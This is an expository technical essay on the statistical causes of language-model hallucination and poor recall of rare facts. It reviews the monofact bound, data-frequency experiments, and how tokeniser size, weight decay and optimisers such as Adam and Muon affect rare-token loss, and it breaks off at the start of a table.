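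Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, in which 200 people appear once and 80 people appear ten times each. The chance that one more statement from the same source would be about someone new can be estimated as the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 20 per cent. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It works because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 has a 20 per cent chance of being about someone the remaining statements don't mention. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. Because it is a share of statements, it differs from the share of people who appear only once, which is 71 per cent (200 of 280).

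Now let a model trained on this corpus write birthday statements of its own. If it writes about new people as often as the source does, about 20 per cent of its statements will concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. There are 365 dates to choose from, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99 per cent probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

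A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood. The number of true facts of some kind is $F$, the number of plausible falsehoods of that kind is $H$, and the number of training texts is $n$. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for pieces of information differ from their frequencies in real text. The theorem assumes that each training text contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and that all unseen facts are, on average, equally likely to be true.

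If the facts are about who ate what for lunch, where and when, falsehoods outnumber truths so heavily that the third term is negligible. For birthdays there are only 364 falsehoods for each truth, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is useless unless more than 82 per cent of statements are monofacts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) removed this weakness and extended the theorem to questions and to "I don't know" answers.

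### From judging statements to generating them

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier problem of judging whether a given statement is valid. Write $V$ for the set of valid statements and $E$ for the set of plausible falsehoods, $p$ for the true distribution of text and $q$ for the model's. Half of the test cases are valid statements drawn from $p$, and the other half are falsehoods drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as accepted whenever $q$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

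$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their actual frequency in text. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid cases that the model rejects plus the share of falsehoods that it accepts.
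2. Every accepted falsehood has a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of falsehoods accepted is therefore no more than the total probability the model gives them, and this is the rate at which it generates them.
3. The share of valid cases rejected differs by at most $\delta$ from the total probability that the model gives to rejected statements.
4. Part of that probability goes to falsehoods, which the model will generate at that rate. The rest goes to valid statements, and since there are at most $|V|$ of these, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, it adds up to at most $|V|/|E|$.

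Suppose 20 per cent of a set of birthday questions are about people who never appear in the corpus. The model answers the other questions correctly, but for these people it gives each date a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date for the people missing from the corpus. This is an error for their true birthdays, which make up 10 per cent of the test. Doubling this gives 20 per cent, the second term subtracts 0.3 points, and $\delta$ is zero because the model's probabilities match the frequencies. The bound is therefore 19.7 per cent, just below the model's actual error rate of 19.95 per cent.

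In practice nobody knows what share of questions will concern unseen people, so Kalai and colleagues use the share of statements in the corpus about people who appear there only once, which adds a term for sampling error. If that share is 20 per cent, the error rate is at least 18 per cent, minus $\delta$, for a corpus with 100 million birthday statements. With one million statements, the lower bound is only about 8 per cent.

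The theorem doesn't imply that models are wrong about facts they saw once. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that makes barely more errors than the bound requires, and a model could match it by remembering every birthday in the corpus and guessing the rest. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many facts the corpus lacks. Collecting more text may not help much, because in data with a power-law distribution, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the sample grows.

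### Why cross-entropy favours guessing

The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small. To argue that it usually is, Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the model's probabilities for all accepted statements by a factor $s$, then rescaling the distribution to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

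Log loss also favours a model that guesses over one that abstains. Suppose the model answers 99 per cent of birthday questions about unseen people with "I don't know". It then states almost no false birthdays. But if real text always answers such questions with a date, the model gives the true date a probability of 1/36,500 instead of 1/365. Its loss on these questions rises by 4.6 nats, which raises its average loss over all birthday questions by 0.92 nats.

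But a low mean loss doesn't guarantee good calibration on birthdays, because rare questions hardly affect the mean. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to correct even small imbalances and that training has removed them.

Training after pretraining can also make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's stated probabilities on a multiple-choice test were close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks mark answers only right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores still reward guessing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one,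 guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has a more than 90 per cent chance of being right.

The bound does not cover many of the facts that models get wrong. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published paper usually appears on several web pages, so models have no statistical reason to invent references, but they still do. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. The bound gives a minimum error rate for an ideal learner, while actual models also fail on facts that were probably in their training data.

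### Experiments that vary the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 entries from a film database. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. The bound allows this gap between the two rates because miscalibration also increased.

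They then kept the monofact rate fixed and repeated some of the training examples. Doubling only about 6 per cent of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, but doubling all of them had no effect because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

The same trial with neural networks gave less consistent results. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, one of two models with separate networks for reading and writing, repeating 5 per cent of the examples late in training reduced hallucinations by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions then stayed roughly level, whereas it kept improving with ordinary training. In the two GPT-2 models, which have the usual language-model design, late repetition increased hallucinations, but early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent.

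Miao and Kearns warn that a model that assigns too much probability to a few facts can hallucinate less just by stating those facts more often. Such a model would be less useful to anyone who wants to know about other facts. Their transformers learned the biographies in fine-tuning, so the experiments support the link between monofacts and hallucination but don't show how strong it is in pretraining.

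### Accuracy by number of documents

Measuring recall of facts that appear in a real corpus requires counting their occurrences. Searching for exact wording misses paraphrases, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They did this for several public corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes of text.

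BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were ten relevant pretraining documents, and over 55 per cent when there were ten thousand. These document counts are rough, because in a check of 300 questions only 33 per cent of the documents counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only about three that state the fact.

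Questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves, because when people answered a second set of questions with the background text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether relevant documents cause recall, Kandpal and colleagues removed every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remainder. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either. The experiment therefore shows that documents cause recall of common facts, but it provides little evidence about how one more document would affect recall of a rare fact.

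Larger models did better at every frequency. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would require more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although their introduction mentions $10^{15}$. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is weak evidence about models trained with different data and methods. More text of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help much, because mostly the same facts were common in all five of their corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

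### Exposure thresholds

Accuracy across thousands of facts could rise gradually even if each fact had a sharp threshold for being learned. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such thresholds by mixing invented biographies into web text. Each of the 320,000 people had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the wording and sentence order varied each time a biography appeared.

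A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 per cent of its training tokens or less. Above 30 per cent, where each biography accounted for about one token in a million, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30 per cent of its tokens, but recalled about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed similar jumps.

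Training for longer made little difference. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the corpus, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The tests of rare words in the last section did not show whether a model needs a certain number of examples or a certain share of the corpus. For these facts, it needed a certain share. The training time needed to reach 40 per cent accuracy grew faster than a power law as the share fell. At a share of 25 per cent, it was more than 2.9 times the time predicted by a power law fitted to higher shares.

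Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who should take whatever has the most value for its size. If a fact makes up a share $f$ of all predictions and takes $b$ bits to store, storing it lowers the mean loss by $fb$ bits. The gain per bit of storage is therefore $f$. The alternative is to use the storage for patterns in the web text. If the lowest possible loss on that text with $M$ bits of storage is $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, one more bit lowers it by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Ignoring the small share of training taken up by the facts, storing a fact is worthwhile only if

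$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

All the biographies were equally common, so they crossed this threshold together. According to this account, the model with the lowest mean loss for its size may learn none of the biographies, even if it has the capacity to store them all. A better optimiser would not fix this, because learning none of them is how the model minimises its mean loss.

The formula also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 per cent. This threshold decreased as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, whereas they had predicted 1.28 from the loss on web text alone. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts roughly 14 times rarer, compared with a predicted 19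 times.

Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so accuracy across a whole encyclopaedia wouldn't show one sudden jump. Gu and colleagues also tested three families of open models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models generally reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular subjects. Within each family, the number of page views at which models reached that accuracy roughly followed a power law in model size. The slopes varied between families, and page views are only a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data.

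If a fact's share of the training data determines whether a model learns it, removing some facts should help the model learn the others. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model, which had recalled almost none of its 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy rose to 24 per cent when they kept 25 per cent of the biographies, to 37 per cent when they kept 50 per cent, and to 40 per cent when they kept 56 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy fell to almost zero. In another experiment, they used real Wikipedia biographies and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. This repeated each fact more often within the same number of tokens, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts. Repeating a whole small domain more often works in the same way.

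### Capacity or forgetting

Another possible explanation, besides limited capacity, is that a model learns a rare fact and then loses it as training on unrelated text changes the same parameters. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) favour this explanation in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They built models from a small network that is always active and a large bank of extra parameters sorted by topic. For each document, the model loads only the parameters for related topics, and training leaves the rest of the bank unchanged.

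In one test, models had to give the atomic numbers of chemical elements. On the 24 or so elements mentioned least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a version that loaded about 10 per cent extra parameters for each question.

The bank protects rare facts from unrelated updates, but it also adds a lot of storage, since it is far larger than the part loaded for any one question. The gain therefore fits either explanation. The failure to learn from 3,000 exposures also fits both, because when a fact makes up a small share of training, more unrelated text comes between its appearances. The capacity account has the advantage that it predicted, at least roughly, how the threshold falls as models grow. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026),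 lists several other causes, including rare names that tokenisers split into many pieces and sampling methods that discard improbable tokens. More than one cause may affect the same fact.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to have stored a fact if it can read a document that contains it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and it rose most for rare facts. The models were then more accurate on rare facts than on common ones, as people were.

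In practice, a system has to find the paragraph first. Models did better at every frequency than from memory when the top three results of a simple keyword search were added to the prompt, and they again improved most on rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding documents about rare facts, so accuracy still depended on frequency, but less than it did without retrieval. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if it contains only the training data, because a model may not retain what it was trained on.

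Retrieval is less useful when the prompt already contains the evidence but the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the patients' relevant symptoms and signs. A document describing the disease might have helped, but the system would first have had to narrow down which disease to look up.

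### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Rule-governed tasks escape the monofact bound, since a model that has learned the rule can apply it to cases it has never seen. Models nevertheless do worse on them when the task or the answer is unusual. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a single correct answer that follows from a simple rule. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

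| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer as text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer as text | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | Probability of the input as text | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |

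The ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

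We would expect errors like this from a predictor that is unsure of its decoding. Suppose two words could fit the same stretch of cipher text, and one fits the letters ten times better but is a thousand times rarer in English. Combining the evidence favours the common word by a hundred to one. Favouring the common word lowers the loss on most text, because people usually encode sensible sentences, but it gives the wrong answer when someone wants an exact decoding of an unusual one. The effect also depends on how well the model has learned the rule, because the probability of the answer as text would make no difference if the model could decode every letter with certainty.

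McCoy and colleagues could not control what GPT-4 had been trained on. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on different corpora with the same settings. On all ten benchmarks, models were more accurate when the word frequencies in their training corpus more closely matched those in the test. When the researchers selected documents from one corpus to better match seven tests, accuracy rose on those tests and did not change consistently on four others. Most of the tests in the study were multiple-choice and compared the probabilities of set answers, so the models did not have to carry out a rule step by step.

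To test a rule directly, Gu and colleagues removed every document containing the word "slope" from a corpus of mathematical web pages and added worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points. After mixing this corpus with ordinary web text, they found thresholds in model size and in the share of mathematical text, as they had with biographies. The coordinates ranged from 0 to 99, which allowed nearly 100 million problems, so a small model couldn't have memorised all the answers. A rule, like a fact, may therefore have to appear often enough in the training data for a model of a given size to learn it.

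Models that write out their reasoning can avoid some of these failures. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the right answer, which is 1. Spelling a word and checking each letter are common operations, even if few people have ever counted the Ds in that word. But one counting task is weak evidence, and a model that decodes a cipher letter by letter may still turn an improbable sentence into a more likely one.

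## Training choices that change rare-token loss but hardly move the average

Two training runs can use the same text and the same cross-entropy loss function, finish with almost the same average loss, and still differ greatly in their loss on rare tokens. The difference then comes from other settings, such as the tokeniser or the optimiser (the algorithm that uses gradients to update the parameters). Several researchers have varied one of these settings while holding the others fixed.

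### Vocabulary size

Developers choose the vocabulary size before training starts. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) compared tokenisers with 24,000, 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000 entries. They trained models on the same 40 billion characters of educational web text, using five random seeds per tokeniser. Each model had 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

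Losses per token aren't comparable between tokenisers, so Chung and Kim added up the losses on the pieces of each word. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits "procurator" into "proc", "ur" and "ator", with losses of 7, 2 and 1 nats. The model's loss on the word is then 10 nats, which we can compare with another model's loss on the single token "procurator".

They also trained on more text and with a larger model. The table gives losses in nats per word.

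| Training run | Vocabulary | 2,500 most frequent words | 20,000 rarest words | Mean over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M parameters, 40 billion characters | 24,000 | 4.07 | 11.18 | 3.179 |
| | 196,000 | 3.98 | 13.40 | 3.136 |
| 85M parameters, 30 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.85 | 10.20 | 2.991 |
| | 196,000 | 3.74 | 11.79 | 2.941 |
| 450M parameters, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.77 | 9.69 | 2.989 |
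| | 196,000 | 3.68 | 12.76 | 2.888 |

In the first run, the typical probability of a rare word fell from about one in 72,000 to one in 660,000, while the mean loss improved by 0.043 nats. Doubling the learning rate, which scales every training step, improved the mean loss by about as much. Someone who tracked only the mean loss would have preferred the larger vocabulary and missed the change in rare words.

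The figures for frequent and rare words seem to weight each word in a group equally, however often it occurs. The 2,500 frequent words make up about three quarters of both the text and the total loss, so their average per occurrence must be close to 3.2 nats, not 4.07. The rare words have very little weight in the mean.

With 24,000 entries, over 95 per cent of the most frequent words are already single tokens, so further entries mostly go to rarer words. Chung and Kim attribute the higher loss on rare words to a lack of data. A model that reads "procurator" in pieces can use what it learned about those pieces from thousands of other words. If the word is a single token, the model must learn its vector from the few passages where the word occurs. The results partly fit this account. The penalty for the larger vocabulary was 2.2 nats in the first run and 1.6 with more text, but 3.1 with the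 larger model.

The lower mean loss also requires more parameters, because every vocabulary entry adds vectors. Going from 24,000 to 49,000 entries raised the parameter count from 122 million to 161 million. When Chung and Kim shrank the rest of the 49,000-entry model to reach 124 million parameters, its mean loss rose to 3.563 nats. The larger vocabulary therefore lowered mean loss only when the rest of the network stayed the same size.

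### Why benchmarks reward the larger vocabulary

Accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks averaged 54.7 per cent with a vocabulary of 24,000 entries and 55.4 per cent with 49,000. Chung and Kim attribute such gains to the frequent words that the training text and the benchmarks share. The 2,500 most frequent words of the training text also make up 72 to 78 per cent of the benchmarks, so a model that predicts these words better also has a lower loss on the benchmarks.

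The overlap makes this plausible but doesn't establish that the answers depend on common words. Most words in a question about a rare disease are common, but the answer may still depend on the disease's name. In machine translation, by contrast, Zouhar and colleagues found that a more uneven token distribution made translations worse. Chung and Kim suggest that this is because the usual translation score penalises every missing word, including rare ones.

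A tokeniser called SuperBPE may simplify the text without creating so many rare tokens. It can merge common sequences across spaces, so that a frequent phrase becomes one token. Chung and Kim calculate that it makes the text more compressible than a standard tokeniser of the same size does and leaves token frequencies less uneven. They don't report its loss on rare words.

Making the model larger lowered the loss on rare words too, but by much less than on frequent words. From about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the loss on frequent words fell by 0.46 nats in the Pythia family and 0.40 in OLMo-2. The loss on rare words fell by 0.06 nats in Pythia and 0.08 in OLMo-2. These figures use word counts from a public web list rather than from the training data.

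This is compatible with Branwen's argument that the later gains from scaling come from unusual cases, because a frequent word can be the difficult part of a sentence. In Branwen's ice cream example, the model must choose between "he" and "she", which are among the most common words in English. A lower loss on frequent words can therefore come from better handling of unusual situations or from better knowledge of stock phrases, and sorting the loss by word can't separate the two.

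### Weight decay

Most pretraining runs use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at each step. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, varied the strength of weight decay while training models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. Besides the ordinary mean, they computed a balanced loss, which averages the loss for each vocabulary item first and then averages across items, so a token that occurs three times counts as much as "the".

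| Weight decay | Mean training loss | Balanced training loss | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

From the weakest setting to the strongest, the balanced loss rose by 0.097 nats and the mean loss by only 0.017. That was still a one-third increase in the mean, so the harm was less hidden than the small absolute change suggests. Accuracy barely changed because the models still nearly always ranked the correct token first, but they became less confident about rare tokens, with the typical probability falling from 94 to 85 per cent.

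Pinto and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model. Giving a token a high probability takes large weights. The resulting reduction in mean loss is proportional to how often the token occurs, but the penalty on the weights is not. The best solution therefore ignores any token whose count is below a threshold, and if all weights have the same penalty, this threshold grows with the square of the weight decay. The trade-off resembles the one Gu and colleagues proposed for facts, with a penalty on weights in place of a limit on storage. But their theorem assumes that the vector summarising each context can take any value and has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries. In language models, this vector typically has a few thousand dimensions, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more.

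The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary pretraining. Its settings imply about 25 passes over 25,000 reviews, and the models had almost memorised them. All the losses in the table are on this training text, so they measure how weight decay limits memorisation, not how well the models would predict rare tokens in new reviews. At a weight decay of 0.1, which Chung and Kim also used, the balanced loss rose by only 0.004 nats. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight decay lowered the training loss of models that saw their data once. Their own experiment shows that a change in the mean can come mostly from rare tokens, but it doesn't show that weight decay worsens the prediction of rare tokens in large pretraining runs.

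### How gradient descent treats a rare token

The optimiser can matter even more, because most of the gradients that reach a rare token come from positions where it does not occur. If the model gives a rare token probability $p$ and a different token comes next, the gradient on the rare token's logit is $p$, so gradient descent lowers the logit slightly. When the rare token does come next, the gradient is $p - 1$, and gradient descent raises the logit by much more.

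Suppose a token occurs once in a million positions and the model always gives it a probability of one in a million. Over a million positions, its logit receives 999,999 downward pushes of one millionth each and one upward push of 0.999999. Gradient descent adds these pushes, which cancel exactly, so the probability stays correct.

Getting there can take a very long time. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each token has its own parameter. If token $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and the step size is $\alpha$, the share of the initial error that remains after $t$ steps is

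$$(1 - \alpha \pi_k)^t$$

With a step size of 10, the error for a token that makes up 5% of the text halves at every step. The error for a token that appears once per million tokens takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A much larger step size would reduce the rare token's error faster but make the common token's updates unstable.

Most developers instead use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. A rare token's parameters usually have small gradients, but the divisor is small too, so common and rare tokens get steps of similar size.

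Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with gradient descent and with Adam, and divided the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent reduced the loss little or not at all on the groups of rarest words, while Adam reduced it on all ten groups. The overall mean loss also differed clearly, because words that are individually rare together make up a large part of any text.

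To test whether uneven frequencies cause this gap, Kunstner and colleagues altered a dataset of handwritten digit images. They added about 10,000 artificial classes with five examples each to the original ten, which had about 5,000 each, so that rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. The same gap appeared when every step used the full dataset, so random sampling of rare classes did not cause it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent, though Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

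### Where adaptive optimisers settle

An optimizer can make fast progress on rare tokens and still leave their probability too low. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that dividing by recent gradient size can have this effect. It is easiest to see in sign descent, which ignores gradient size and moves each parameter by a fixed amount. If a token appears in one batch out of 100, its logit goes up by one step and down by 99, and it keeps falling however low the token's probability already is.

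Adam's version of the problem is milder. Its divisor is the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At each step, the average keeps a share $\beta_2$ of its old value and takes the rest from the new squared gradient, so with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ its memory lasts about 20 steps. Kar analyses RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, for a token that appears at regular intervals:

1. When the token appears, its large gradient enters the running average immediately, so the optimiser divides the upward push by a large number.
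2. Until the next appearance, the average decays and the divisor shrinks. The downward gradients stay the same size, but each produces a larger step than the one before.
3. At the token's true frequency, the gradients would cancel but the steps don't. The logit falls until the downward gradients are small enough for the steps to balance.

How far it falls depends on the token's frequency $f$ and the number of tokens $B$ in a batch, through the quantity

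$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{fB}$$

This is the average number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. When appearances are many steps apart, the ratio of the model's probability to the true frequency approaches

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

The ratio is 0.975 at $\kappa = 0.1$, 0.77 at 1, 0.22 at 5 and 0.03 at 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the ratio, because upward and downward steps shrink together.

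### Small and large batches

The bias becomes substantial at about $\kappa = 1$, where a token gets roughly three quarters of the probability it should. The token frequency at which this happens depends heavily on batch size. The middle row uses settings from *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), and the other two rows are calculated for $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

| Tokens per batch | $\beta_2$ | Frequency at which $\kappa = 1$ |
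|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.95 | One in 82,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.98 | One in 52 million |
| 4,000,000 | 0.95 | One in 80 million |

With four million tokens per batch instead of 4,096, a token must therefore be about a thousand times rarer before the bias matters. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 entries and the $k$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. With the small batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for about 93 per cent of the entries, and the formula gives the rarest entry a probability less than a hundredth of its true frequency. With the large batch, even the rarest entry's probability is only 0.4 per cent too low. Real vocabularies contain some entries much rarer than this rule implies, but Kar agrees that the bias affects only extremely rare tokens in large pretraining runs. Fine-tuning is more prone to the bias because it often uses small batches.

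The formula is exact only when a token appears at regular intervals. When tokens appeared at random in Kar's simulations, those with $\kappa$ near 5 had about 3 per cent of their true frequency, compared with the 22 per cent the formula predicts. The result is lower because unusually long gaps between appearances reduce the share more than unusually short gaps raise it.

Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities, using batches of 256. The last column averages over tokens that are expected to appear in fewer than one in twenty batches.

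| Optimiser | Loss on new text | Excess loss (KL divergence) | Rare tokens' probability relative to their frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.467 | 0.094 | 0.80 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 3.603 | 0.228 | 0.07 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 3.537 | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| AMSGrad | 3.500 | 0.124 | 0.87 |
| Coupled Adam | 3.499 | 0.124 | 0.84 |

AMSGrad uses the largest value the running average has reached, so its divisor can't shrink between a token's appearances. Coupled Adam shares one average across the vocabulary. As the theory predicts, both largely avoid the bias, and so does Adam with a longer memory. Mean loss also differed between optimisers, by up to 0.136 nats, and Kar doesn't determine how much of that came from rare tokens.

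These results are compatible with those of Kunstner and colleagues, which concern the speed of learning rather than its end point. Gradient descent moves towards the correct probability but may take too long to reach it. Adam approaches it quickly but then settles too low if the token is rare enough relative to the batch. Kar's gradient descent run also ended slightly low, at 0.80, which Kar attributes to unfinished training. Gradient descent had time to catch up on this small problem, with about ten passes over the data, but may not in a large run.

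Kar's paper is a single-author preprint with experiments small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The theory covers a token's overall frequency, not its use in particular contexts. A model could predict "procurator" exactly as often as it occurs, but in the wrong sentences.

### Muon and rare associations

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every parameter separately. It factors the accumulated gradient into perpendicular directions as $USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strength of each direction. It then updates the weights using $UV^\top$ alone, which gives all the directions equal strength.

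Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that this helps with rare facts. They model part of a transformer as a memory that links the vector for one phrase, such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in", to the vector for another, such as "New York City". If two facts use perpendicular vectors and the more common one contributes a gradient 100 times as large, gradient descent takes a step 100 times as large for that fact, while Muon takes equal steps for both. They prove that, in a one-layer version of this model, Muon learns common and rare facts evenly, whereas how evenly Adam learns them depends on how the vectors represent the facts.

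They then trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps. The validation loss was 3.924 nats with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content between positions lowered the loss to 3.586, nearly the full gain. Using it only for the matrices that determine where attention goes gave a loss of 3.893. Most of the gain thus came from the parts of the network that earlier research had linked to stored associations.

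In a separate test with facts of very uneven frequency, both optimisers did well on common facts, but Muon did better on rare ones. This supports the account more directly than the web-text experiment, where a difference of 0.36 nats means Muon was simply further along after the same number of steps. Showing an advantage on rare facts in pretraining would require comparing models at equal mean loss.

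Muon also doesn't remove the bias that Kar describes, because developers normally still train the output layer with Adam or AdamW. Wang and colleagues and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* both describe this setup. A model could therefore learn rare associations faster in its hidden layers while its output layer still gave very rare tokens too little probability.

### Rare languages pushed aside by common ones

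The many small downward pushes may also damage what a model learns about a rare token's meaning. *Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2025) gives the example of a text that names the singer of "Don't Worry, Be Happy", where the next word is "Bobby". The model should learn that "Bob" is wrong, because people often wrongly credit the song to Bob Marley. The text teaches nothing useful about "cat", but cross-entropy pushes the vector for "cat" away from this context too. A word from a language with little training text has few informative examples to offset such pushes, unlike a common word.

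Turumtaev tested this with a tiny character-level model trained on Shakespeare. A second set of 65 symbols replaced the usual characters in 2 per cent of the training sentences, creating an artificial rare language with the same content as the common one. For the 14 rarest symbols, gradients from unrelated positions were larger on average than gradients from positions where the symbol was relevant.

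The proposed remedy has two parts, thresholding and separated embeddings. Thresholding removes a symbol from the softmax whenever its logit is more than a set margin below that of the correct symbol, so the symbol gets no gradient at that position. This changes the loss, as do the reweighted losses in the next section. Separated embeddings change only the optimiser's updates. AdamW normally treats all the symbols' vectors as one matrix and keeps moving each vector with momentum from earlier steps, even when its current gradient is zero. Storing the vectors separately lets the optimiser skip those without a gradient. Separated embeddings alone would do little, because ordinary cross-entropy gives every symbol a gradient at every position.

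| Training method | Common language: perplexity | Common language: accuracy | Rare language: perplexity | Rare language: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 5.04 | 51.9% | 10.65 | 31.5% |
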